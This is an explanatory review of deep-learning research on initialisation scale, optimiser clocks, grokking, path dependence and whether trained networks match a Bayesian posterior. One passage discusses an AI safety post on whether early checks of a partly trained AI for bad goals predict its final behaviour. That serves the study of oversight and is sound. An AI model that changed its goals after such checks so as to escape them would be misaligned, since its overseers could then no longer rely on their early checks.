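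Initialisation memory is how much the final network still depends on the initialisation scale. Das and colleagues measured it by averaging test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, then subtracting the lowest average from the highest.

With batches of 128 images, plain SGD fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale. Its test accuracy was 85.0% at the smallest scale, 67.5% at the ordinary one and 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam ran without weight decay, so that can't explain its small spread.

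With batches of 16, the spread was 22.8 points for SGD and 1.6 for Adam. Adam reached its lowest validation loss before it had fitted the training data, so the 1.6-point spread is between networks that had not yet fitted it. But the gap was still small after all 300 epochs, when Adam's validation accuracy was 87.9% from the smallest starting weights and 88.6% from the largest.

Part of SGD's difficulty probably comes from batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. If a layer's weights are ten times larger, the normalisation cancels the increase and the network computes the same function. But the gradient is ten times smaller, so each step changes the weights by a hundredth as much relative to their size. Raising σ from 0.1 to 2.5 shrinks this relative change by a factor of 625. Large starting weights therefore act much like a tiny step size, and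 SGD did need many more epochs to fit the data from them.

Longer training did not narrow the spread in accuracy between starting scales. Das and colleagues trained networks at five of the scales for 5,000 epochs with a constant step size, and the spread stayed at about 26 points with batches of 128 and 22 with batches of 16. They used only one seed for this, but in the main experiment SGD's accuracy at a given scale varied by less than a point between seeds.

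A standard, well-tuned recipe removed the dependence on the starting scale. With a step size of 0.1, batches of 128, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, SGD reached 94.2% test accuracy from both σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5, the only two scales compared. Augmentation alone, at the low step size, reduced the spread only from 26.5 to 18.9 points.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues propose measuring how long the starting weights keep their influence with three "clocks" instead of epochs. Each clock adds up the strength of one influence that can erase traces of the starting weights. A network with two weights, a and b, and output ab illustrates the reasoning behind the clocks. Under gradient flow, a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training.

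With weight decay of strength λ, a² − b² shrinks as exp(−2λt), where the training time t is the sum of the step sizes η. The amount of shrinkage therefore depends on λ Σ η.

Finite steps also shrink a² − b², much as they shrank the product uᵢvᵢ in the diagonal linear network. If g is the slope of the loss in ab, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². Near a good fit, the average of g is close to zero, so g² comes mostly from mini-batch noise and is inversely proportional to the batch size. The noise clock, which measures how much this noise has shrunk a² − b², is therefore Σ η² divided by the batch size.

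Adam moves every weight by roughly η, so the changes in a² and b² no longer cancel. Their difference changes in proportion to η at each step, so the clock is Σ η, the sum of the learning rates. Adam can alter a trace of the starting weights this fast, but it doesn't necessarily erase it. If Adam moves a and b by equal amounts, it preserves a − b instead of a² − b².

For SGD, the clocks track the measured spreads fairly well. These readings ignore the gradual reduction of the step size in the 300-epoch runs:

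| SGD setting | Clock | Reading | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.001, batch 128, 300 epochs | Noise | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | Noise | 0.012 | about 26 |
| Step size 0.01, batch 128 | Noise | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| Step size 0.01, batch 16 | Noise | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| Step size 0.001, weight decay 0.01, batch 128 | Weight decay | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| Step size 0.01, weight decay 0.001, batch 128 | Weight decay | 0.94 | 17.4 |
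| Step size 0.01, weight decay 0.005, batch 128 | Weight decay | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The two runs with a weight-decay reading of 0.94 ended with almost the same spread, although their step sizes differed by a factor of ten. However, most of these settings were run with only one seed. The formulas also come from linear models, and Das and colleagues use them to organise their results without claiming a theorem about ResNets.

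### Tiny changes at the start

A test of scale leaves out most of what the starting weights contain, including their directions, the biases and the relative sizes of the layers. It also averages over seeds before comparing scales, so networks from different seeds could compute quite different functions without affecting the result.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive training is to the exact weights. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen moment, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, with the same image distortions, so any later difference between them came from that change. After training, they measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the loss rises along this line, the copies have ended in separate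 valleys, and the height of the rise is called the barrier.

Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so Kwok and colleagues reordered one copy's units to match the other's. This did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

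Larger batches and a slower initial increase in the step size made training less sensitive to such changes, while Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for scale, where small batches, Adam and weight decay reduced the influence of the starting weights. The two studies used different networks and settings, so the comparison is tentative, but their findings are compatible. A training procedure can make the size of the starting weights irrelevant while their exact values still determine which valley the network ends in.

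### Do the differences between runs matter?

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) found the same sensitivity but argued that it is mostly harmless. After 128 epochs of training, networks with one starting weight multiplied by 1.001 disagreed with the unchanged networks on 5.14% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

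These networks make different mistakes but are almost equally accurate. Jordan trained 60,000 of them for 64 epochs each. Their accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and the worst. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage on the first half came mostly from chance success on those particular images. Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test images came has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

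Some variation on a finite test set is unavoidable if the runs are calibrated as a group. Calibration means, for example, that when 30% of runs label an image a cat, it is a cat about 30% of the time. Take a problem with two classes, and let q be the share of runs that label a given image positive. The image is then positive with probability q, so the average error on it is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

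For each image, the variance of the error between runs is q(1 − q), which is half the average error. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the error rate on n test images is the average error divided by 2n. With an average error of 5% on 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points, even if all the networks are equally good on the full distribution. This formula closely matched the variation between runs on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

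The argument applies only to networks trained for long enough and tested on familiar kinds of data. After only 4 epochs, the estimated standard deviation on the full distribution was 0.52 points, so some seeds really were better than others. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.03 points on ordinary images but 0.18 to 0.26 points on three collections of unusual images, such as sketches. The 270 Transformers trained on parentheses are a more extreme case.

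### Grokking

A network's behaviour on new data can also change long after it has fitted the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Grokking* with a small Transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. One task was division, with 9,312 possible equations. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of the equations.

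Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the half of the data held out from training barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Stopping at step 10,000 would have left a network that had memorised its examples and could do almost nothing else. The loss on the held-out equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000. A rise in this loss is the usual warning sign, but stopping when it began would have ended training well before the network generalised.

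The delay grew quickly as the data became scarcer. On a task about combining permutations, with 25–30% of the equations available for training, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise within 100,000 steps, compared with most other changes to training. For some operations the network never generalised within that limit, though it might have with longer training.

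### Large starting weights and weak weight decay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay to the norm of the weights. They minimised the training loss at each of many fixed norms. The training loss was close to zero at every norm above a threshold, but the test loss was low only near a particular norm, w_c.

A network that starts with a large norm w₀ quickly finds a fit nearby. The training loss then hardly pushes the weights any further, so if weight decay of strength γ is the only other influence, the norm shrinks as w₀ exp(−γt). It reaches w_c at time

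t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the delay. With no weight decay or other regularisation, the network keeps the first fit it finds.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained networks to imitate another network from 100 examples. When the starting weights were twice the usual size, the networks took the same time to fit the examples whatever the weight decay, but the time they took to generalise was inversely proportional to it. Without weight decay, they did not generalise within 100,000 steps. When the starting weights were half the usual size, the networks generalised quickly in every case.

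Training a network on only 1,000 MNIST images with enlarged starting weights induced grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy. In arithmetic tasks, the delay appears even with ordinary starting weights, because memorising the examples makes the weights grow. Keeping the weight norm small during training almost eliminated the delay.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found the same relationships in 293 runs on modular arithmetic and parities. The delay was inversely proportional to both the weight decay λ and the step size η, and it grew with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms before and after generalisation. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a delay of the order of (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps for linear models trained with momentum β. Without momentum, this becomes 1/(ηλ) steps, which is when the weight-decay clock λ Σ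 η of Das and colleagues reaches 1.

### A change of preference during training

We can tell from the norm when the network moves, but not why the new solution generalises better. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Lyu and colleagues that large starting weights and weak weight decay can change the implicit bias during training. Training first favours the solutions of the lazy regime, and later those with the smallest norm or, in classification, those that separate the classes by the widest margin.

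The diagonal linear network, with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², shows such a change exactly. With weight decay λ, its equations are

duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ − λuᵢ  and  dvᵢ/dt = +2gᵢvᵢ − λvᵢ

The new terms shrink uᵢ and vᵢ in the same proportion. They leave the ratio uᵢ/vᵢ unchanged and multiply the product uᵢvᵢ by exp(−2λt), so the earlier formula for the coefficients becomes

βᵢ = 2(α exp(−λt))² sinh(Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ)

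At time t, the network is therefore very close to the fit it would have reached without weight decay from starting weights of size α exp(−λt). As this effective size falls, training shifts from favoring fits with a small Euclidean norm to favoring fits with a small ℓ₁ norm.

Suppose α = 10 and λ = 0.001, and the only training example is again the input (2, 1) with answer 2. The network fits it within 0.01 time units and never misses it by more than 0.0003 after that. Its prediction on the new input (0, 1) goes on changing:

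| Time | Effective starting size | Prediction on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.400 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 0.398 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.341 |
| 4,000 | 0.18 | 0.169 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.066 |
| 7,000 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

If the true rule is y = x₁, the right prediction is 0. The network then appears to make little progress for the first 2,000 time units, and most of the improvement comes between times 3,000 and 5,000. If the right prediction is 0.4 instead, the network's prediction in the same run starts out correct and then moves away from the right value.

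### Grokking without weight decay

Grokking does not require weight decay. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used Adam without it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites other counterexamples, including grokking on MNIST and film reviews while the weight norm was increasing.

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation of grokking that doesn't require the norm to fall. As *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) summarises it, grokking is a transition from the lazy to the rich regime. The network first fits the training data with its random starting features and generalises only once those features change. If training stops before this transition, the final function is still based on the starting features.

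For this to happen, something must keep moving the weights after the network has fitted the data. In classification, the loss can keep moving them because it never quite reaches zero. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower the loss by making its predictions more confident.

### How different can two near-perfect fits be?

In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) compared solutions that fit the data almost equally well, without analyzing the training process. They considered noiseless linear regression with far more coefficients than examples, where only a few coefficients in the true rule are non-zero. With 1,000 examples and a million coefficients, for instance, about 70 would be non-zero.

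One family of penalties combines the ℓ₁ norm with a penalty on the largest coefficient, in a mix set by a number κ. For κ below 1, the solution recovers the true rule. For κ above 1, it generalises as badly as a model that always predicts zero. In both cases, the training error approaches zero as the problem grows. An arbitrarily small change in the penalty can therefore switch the solution between perfect and useless generalisation without visibly changing how well it fits the training data.

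Kur and colleagues also varied the strength of more common penalties, with the numbers of examples and coefficients growing in proportion. As the training error approached zero, the test error could drop sharply, and the drop was larger for sparser rules and for penalties closer to the ℓ₁ norm. Two stopping points with nearly equal training error can then give very different functions. The theorems describe the solutions of penalised problems, not an optimiser's steps, so they do not predict how long the improvement takes. In the experiments by Kur and colleagues, diagonal linear networks and Transformers trained on modular arithmetic behaved broadly as the theory suggests.

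### Do early checks predict the final network?

If a network can change so much after fitting its data, the result of a check halfway through training may not hold for the final network. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, discussed whether developers could test a partly trained AI system for bad goals, or correct them early, and rely on the result later. The post defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training.

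If path dependence is high, what a network learns early shapes what it learns later. Different runs can then end in different places, but an early check is informative and an early intervention lasts. If path dependence is low, all runs end in much the same place, and later learning can replace whatever an early check found. The post gives grokking-like transitions as one way this could happen.

The post separates two kinds of consistency: how well the middle of a run predicts its end, and how well one run predicts another. It leaves open whether more of one means less of the other. In the small models, this varies:

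| Model | Do different starts agree at the end? | Does an early check predict the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-weight model, random starting weights | No | Yes, because a − 2b never changes |
| Two-weight model, starting at zero | Yes | Yes, because a is always twice b |
| Diagonal network with weight decay, various starting scales | Yes | No, if the scale is large |

For larger networks, the evidence depends on what one wants to predict. Kwok and colleagues found that after a brief early phase, small changes rarely send a run to a different valley, so checks made after that phase are more promising. According to one comment on the post, induction heads (attention heads that help a language model continue repeated patterns) form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes, which is evidence for low path dependence.

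A small, deliberate change early in training can alter the outcome even when almost all random seeds agree, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that early events don't matter. Random seeds only sample what ordinary randomness produces. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁵ is too rare to appear in an experiment, but selecting it deliberately takes only about 50 bits of information, which a short intervention can supply.

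For instance, when the diagonal network without weight decay starts with weights of about 0.01, it fits the example (2, 1) with coefficients close to (1, 0) for practically every seed. But training it first on a different example, the input (0, 1) with answer 2, raises b to 2 and leaves a near 0. When training then returns to the original example, 2a + b is already 2, so the gradient vanishes and the network stays at (0, 2). To start near that point by chance, the network would need a weight more than 100 times the typical size.

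Fitting the starting weights to random labels was a nudge of this kind in a real network, because it lowered test accuracy far more than any ordinary seed did.

Whether this counts as path dependence depends partly on the definition. A nudge changes the training procedure, so the original procedure can almost always learn one function while the nudged procedure almost always learns another. The nudge's effect also has to last through the rest of training, and the effect of the random labels disappeared under the usual training aids. In the diagonal network, weight decay of 0.001 would gradually move the weights from (0, 2) towards (1, 0), but getting halfway would take about 5,000 time units. If training stopped before then, the nudge would still largely determine the final function.

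## How much of the learned distribution is already present in random weights?

When researchers train the same network many times, some functions turn up far more often than others. The training procedure may be the cause, or it may be that more weight settings compute those functions, so that even a crude search would find them often. Untrained networks with random weights help to tell these explanations apart.

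### From prior to posterior

For a single unit, we can work out the prior over functions, P(f), exactly. Suppose the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise, each input is 0 or 1, and both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve around zero. On (0, 0) the output is always 0. On (1, 0) it depends on the sign of w₁, on (0, 1) on the sign of w₂, and on (1, 1) on the sign of their sum. If the two weights have the same sign, these last three outputs are the same. If they have opposite signs, the weight with the larger absolute value determines the output on (1, 1). The unit can therefore compute six functions, two with probability 1/4 and four with probability 1/8.

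Now let the training data S consist of the input (1, 0) with answer 1. The Bayesian posterior is

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, here 1/2.

| Function | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (1, 1) | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x₁ but not x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

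The data rule out the functions that don't fit and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so any preference among the functions that fit comes from the prior.

### Random networks favour simple functions

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) estimated the prior of a larger network. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so a function is a list of 128 binary outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

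The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1% of the sample. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would practically never appear twice. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, since 10¹⁰ draws are too few to measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰.

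The common functions were also simple. To measure complexity, the researchers ran a Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm over the list of answers and counted the new chunks it had to store. A list of 128 zeros has the lowest score, 7, and irregular lists have high scores. This is a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the list, which no algorithm can compute in general. A result from algorithmic information theory gives a ceiling on the probability of a function with complexity K(f):

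P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of about 1,000. The result requires, among other things, that the rule for turning weights into functions is simple and that many settings of the weights give the same function. The evidence that a network is biased comes from the sampling. The bound does not prove it, because a prior that treats all functions equally also satisfies the bound.

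### How strong does the preference have to be?

Suppose three functions fit the data, with complexities of 10, 15 and 20 bits, and the prior is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is a function's complexity. Their posterior probabilities are about 96.9%, 3.0% and 0.1%. Far more than three functions fit real data, though, and most of them are complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K.

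Take the seven-input network and a true rule with a complexity of 30 bits, and let the training data contain 64 of the 128 answers. An unrelated function matches all 64 by chance with probability 2^(−64), so about 2^(K − 64) functions of complexity K do so. If the prior is proportional to 2^(−aK), these functions together have a weight of

2^(K − 64) × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1 − a)K − 64)

and the true rule has a weight of 2^(−30a). With a = 1, the chance fits at all 128 levels of complexity add up to 2^(−57), and the true rule outweighs them by a factor of over 100 million. With a = 0.5, the true rule weighs 2^(−15), while the chance fits at K = 128 alone weigh 1. The rule is still 2⁴⁹ times as probable as any single one of them, but there are so many that the posterior almost never picks it. (The calculation leaves out functions that differ from the rule on only a few inputs.)

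In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this by weakening the preference. They used tanh units because with ReLU units the prior hardly depends on the size of the random weights. In a deep tanh network with large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs. The researchers increased σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights, from 1 to 8 in a network with ten layers and seven inputs.

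At σ_w = 1, each function became less likely as complexity rose, but the number of functions grew. These effects roughly cancelled, so all levels of complexity were about equally likely in total. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but a random network was far more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one. The researchers trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 starts each, using a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples with the most errors. The σ_w = 8 network made many more errors on the remaining inputs when the rule was simple, and both networks did badly when it was very complex. Larger σ_w also raised the test error of tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

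Changing σ_w changes both the prior and the starting point of training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the prior. Larger starting weights can lead to worse solutions by keeping a network in the lazy regime. But Mingard and colleagues also multiplied each network's prior by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. For both values of σ_w, the product closely matched the complexities of the functions the trained networks learned. A more direct test is to compare trained networks with the posterior one function at a time.

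### Does SGD sample the posterior?

In a linear model, gradient descent can sample the posterior exactly. In the two-weight model with random starting weights, gradient descent never changes a − 2b. Keeping only the random weights that satisfy 2a + b = 2, which gives the posterior, doesn't affect the distribution of a − 2b either, because a − 2b and 2a + b are independent. Predictions on (0, 1) therefore have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.89 under both gradient descent and the posterior. Adam's predictions have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.94, so Adam does not sample this posterior.

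The prior can also account for a preference for small ℓ₁ norms that seemed to come from gradient descent. In the diagonal linear network, each coefficient is β = u² − v². If u and v are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability density of β falls roughly as exp(−|β|/2σ²) away from zero. For small σ, the posterior therefore concentrates on fits with a small ℓ₁ norm, which gradient descent from small starting weights also favors.

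In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues made the comparison for non-linear networks. Their main example was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They compared a million SGD runs with a million samples from an approximate posterior, distinguishing functions by their predictions on 100 test images.

SGD's average error was 1.88% and the posterior's was 1.61%. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. A few tens of functions, out of about 10³⁰ possible, accounted for 90% of the probability in both samples, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The frequencies also correlated for Adam and three other optimisers, and for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews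 and a small network on radar data.

The researchers drew the posterior samples from a Gaussian process, which describes a random network in the limit of infinite width, because drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 labels would take far too long. In that limit, the outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances can be calculated from the architecture. For squared error, with the training labels treated as target values of −1 and +1, there is an exact formula for the distribution given those labels. For the more common cross-entropy loss, the researchers needed a further approximation, and the agreement was looser.

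The agreement also depends on the prior. In an earlier comparison on the seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement with a Gaussian process whose weights had a standard deviation parameter of 10, and much worse agreement when that parameter was 1.

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement between the optimiser and the posterior by the huge differences in how much of the weight space each function occupies. If one function occupies a billion times as much as another, the details of the optimiser are unlikely to make training find the smaller one more often. The agreement should therefore weaken when the differences are smaller, and it did when 20% of the MNIST training labels were randomised. The shared functions then made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with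 5.8% for the posterior.

### Where the agreement breaks down

Later experiments found larger differences even with correct labels. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, compared a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with its Gaussian process. The two models' accuracy differed by only 1.4 percentage points, but they classified different images correctly. The Gaussian process misclassified two images about 75% of the time, while the trained network misclassified them about 5% of the time. Mingard attributes this to features the network learned during training, and concludes that the prior over functions is not enough to understand generalisation.

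Mingard also trained five-layer tanh networks on MNIST with Adam and compared them with posterior samples, which are random networks that fit the data. At σ_w = 1, the two had almost the same error, 0.29% for the trained networks and 0.23% for the samples. At σ_w = 5, the trained networks had an error of 9.8%, compared with 41.0% for the samples. A majority vote over many samples would also have had an error of about 10%, so Adam had moved each network close to the posterior's average prediction, whereas a sampler would have reproduced the full spread around it.

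### Same landmarks, different routes

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network small enough that they could compare the path of training with the posterior in detail. The network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. Only one of the six is non-zero at a time. The output is r(WᵀWx + b), where r is the ReLU and each column of the weight matrix W represents one input as an arrow in the plane. In some solutions the arrows form a regular hexagon. In others, five of them form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. The gradient is zero in both arrangements.

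With n training examples, the posterior probability of the region around such a point is roughly exp(−F), where

F = nL + λ ln n + constant

L is the loss there. In these two cases, the local learning coefficient λ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights changes the loss. The pentagon has L = 0.069 and λ = 7, while the hexagon has L = 0.048 and λ = 8.5. With few examples, the pentagon's smaller λ gives it most of the probability. As the number of examples n increases, nL grows faster than λ ln n, so most of the probability moves to the hexagon, which has the lower loss. The theory predicted a switch at about 600 examples, and the sampled posterior switched between 600 and 700.

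Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The loss plateaued at the values for these polygons and their variants, and training moved from points with high loss and low λ to points with low loss and high λ. But the researchers never observed SGD moving from the pentagon to the hexagon. The posterior depends only on the size and loss of each region, whereas SGD has to travel between regions, which may be far apart or separated by a high barrier.

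They propose that transitions seen in training usually have a counterpart in the posterior, but stress that a transition in the posterior need not appear in training. They started SGD either near a square arrangement or at samples from the posterior given 100 examples, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary random starts lead to the hexagon.

### The volume around a trained network

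Nobody can count functions for large networks, but one can estimate the volume of weight space around a trained network in which its outputs stay nearly the same. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure how far they can move from the trained weights in random directions before the outputs change by more than a fixed amount. In a network with N weights, the volume depends on the average of the N-th power of these distances. They then adjust for how likely the random starting weights are to fall in the region. For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate the probability of landing in the region by chance as about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

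Such estimates are very sensitive to distance. In a network with 3.4 million weights, making every distance 1% longer increases the volume by a factor of about 10^14,700. The result depends mostly on a few directions in which the distance is unusually long, and a random sample of directions will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by sampling flat directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

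The researchers used the method on two image networks with 3.4 million weights each. Both fitted the CIFAR-10 training data, but one had been trained to do badly on a separate set of images. The region around this network was smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This result is a correlation between volume and generalisation. It doesn't show that training reaches regions in proportion to their volume, because the estimate measures the region around the final weights, not the set of starting weights that lead there.

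Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. One reason is that gradient descent with the right kind of added noise samples from it only after unrealistically long training.

Another reason is that SGD gives the wrong distribution within a valley. Near a minimum, gradient flow shrinks the distance to it along a direction with curvature h in proportion to exp(−ht), while the posterior's width in that direction is proportional to 1/√h if the prior is broad. For two directions with curvatures of 1 and 4, the posterior is twice as wide along the flatter one. But if the starting weights are equally spread in both directions, the trained weights at time 2 are about 400 times as spread out along the flatter one, and the ratio keeps growing. Mini-batch noise doesn't correct this, because it is typically stronger in the steeper directions.

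Scherlis and Belrose consider a weaker claim more plausible, that the probability of training ending in a given valley is proportional to the prior probability of that valley's low-loss region. With the pentagon and hexagon, for example, this claim could also fail if training cannot get from one valley to the other.

### What matching frequencies leave open

We can miss a lot by comparing frequencies, as the unit with two weights shows. Suppose we train it with gradient descent on the single example (1, 0) with answer 1. Only w₁ changes, since the second input is 0. If training stops at the first correct answer, a w₁ that started negative ends just above zero. If training continues with a loss that keeps falling as the answer becomes more confident, w₁ eventually exceeds the size of w₂.

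| Function | Posterior | Training until the first fit | Much longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| x₁ | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| x₁ but not x₂ | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |

The most common function has the same probability in all three columns, but the last function's probability ranges from 0% to 37.5%. All three methods output 1 half the time on (0, 1), so testing only that input would not distinguish them. On (1, 1), they output 1 in 75%, 62.5% and 100% of cases.

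The MNIST comparison has the same two limitations. A million runs give almost no information about outcomes with a probability well below one in a million, and Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that they can only conjecture how often SGD finds functions with high error. The 100 test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the comparison doesn't test unusual inputs. The Transformers trained on parentheses agreed almost perfectly on inputs from the same source as their training data but followed different rules on unusual ones.

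Even on ordinary test images, the part that the posterior leaves unexplained can matter in practice, for example when choosing a batch size. When Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 more than doubled the average error, from 1.13% to 2.67%. They call such effects second-order because both figures are tiny compared with the 50% error of guessing.

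### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues identify three steps in explanations of this kind. Researchers find that a learning method favours some of the functions that fit the data, describe those functions as simple, and assume that simple functions generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step, arguing that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an established principle. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on how one describes it. The Lempel-Ziv score, for instance, depends on the order of the 128 inputs, so shuffling them can make a regular pattern irregular without changing the function.

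The experiments with seven inputs do more than restate that networks generalise, because the researchers measured complexity separately from test error. The preference for simple functions predicted both where the networks would succeed and where they would fail. But the failures on complex rules support Sterkenburg and colleagues' point that this preference helps only if the true rule is simple in the relevant sense.

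Valle Pérez and colleagues also use a theorem that links the prior to generalisation without mentioning simplicity. If a learner samples from the posterior, its expected error ε on new data satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1)

The bound on the error is low when random weights are relatively likely to produce the training labels. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. That bound corresponds to a probability P(S) of about 2^(−2,000) that random weights produce the training labels, compared with 2^(−10,000) for the average labelling. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%.

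This replaces the general appeal to simplicity with a quantity that one can estimate from the training data and the architecture. For trained networks, the guarantee still depends on the doubtful assumption that SGD samples from the posterior. The theorem also takes the match between prior and data as given, so it does not explain why random networks are so much more likely to produce the labels of real digits than arbitrary labels.

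## Do randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

For a small enough training set, a method called guess and check can sample the Bayesian posterior directly, without the infinite-width approximation of the previous section. It draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits every training example. It uses no gradients and each draw is independent of earlier ones, so if the resulting networks generalise, the optimiser can't be the reason.

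Drawing random networks until one fits the training data takes 1/P(S) guesses on average, where P(S) is the probability that a random network produces all the training labels. With two classes, n examples have 2ⁿ possible labellings, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the average probability of a labelling is 2^(−n). A labelling with that probability takes about 65,000 guesses for 16 examples, 4 billion for 32 and 10³⁰ for 100. Real labels usually take fewer, because random networks are more likely to compute simple functions, but the number still grows too fast for the method to work with more than a few dozen examples. With ten classes, the average probability falls to 10^(−n).

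### How a blind search can generalise

A network with error rate ε on new data gets all n independent training examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Each added example therefore removes a larger share of the bad networks than of the good ones. Suppose one random network in a million has an error rate of 5% and all the others have 50%. Among the networks that fit n examples, the ratio of good to bad is about 10^(−6) × (0.95/0.5)ⁿ.

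| Training examples | Good networks among those that fit | Average test accuracy of a guessed network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 51.3% |
| 24 | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 94.9% |

Good networks become the majority of those that fit the data at about 22 examples. If good networks were a million times rarer, this would take only 22 more examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

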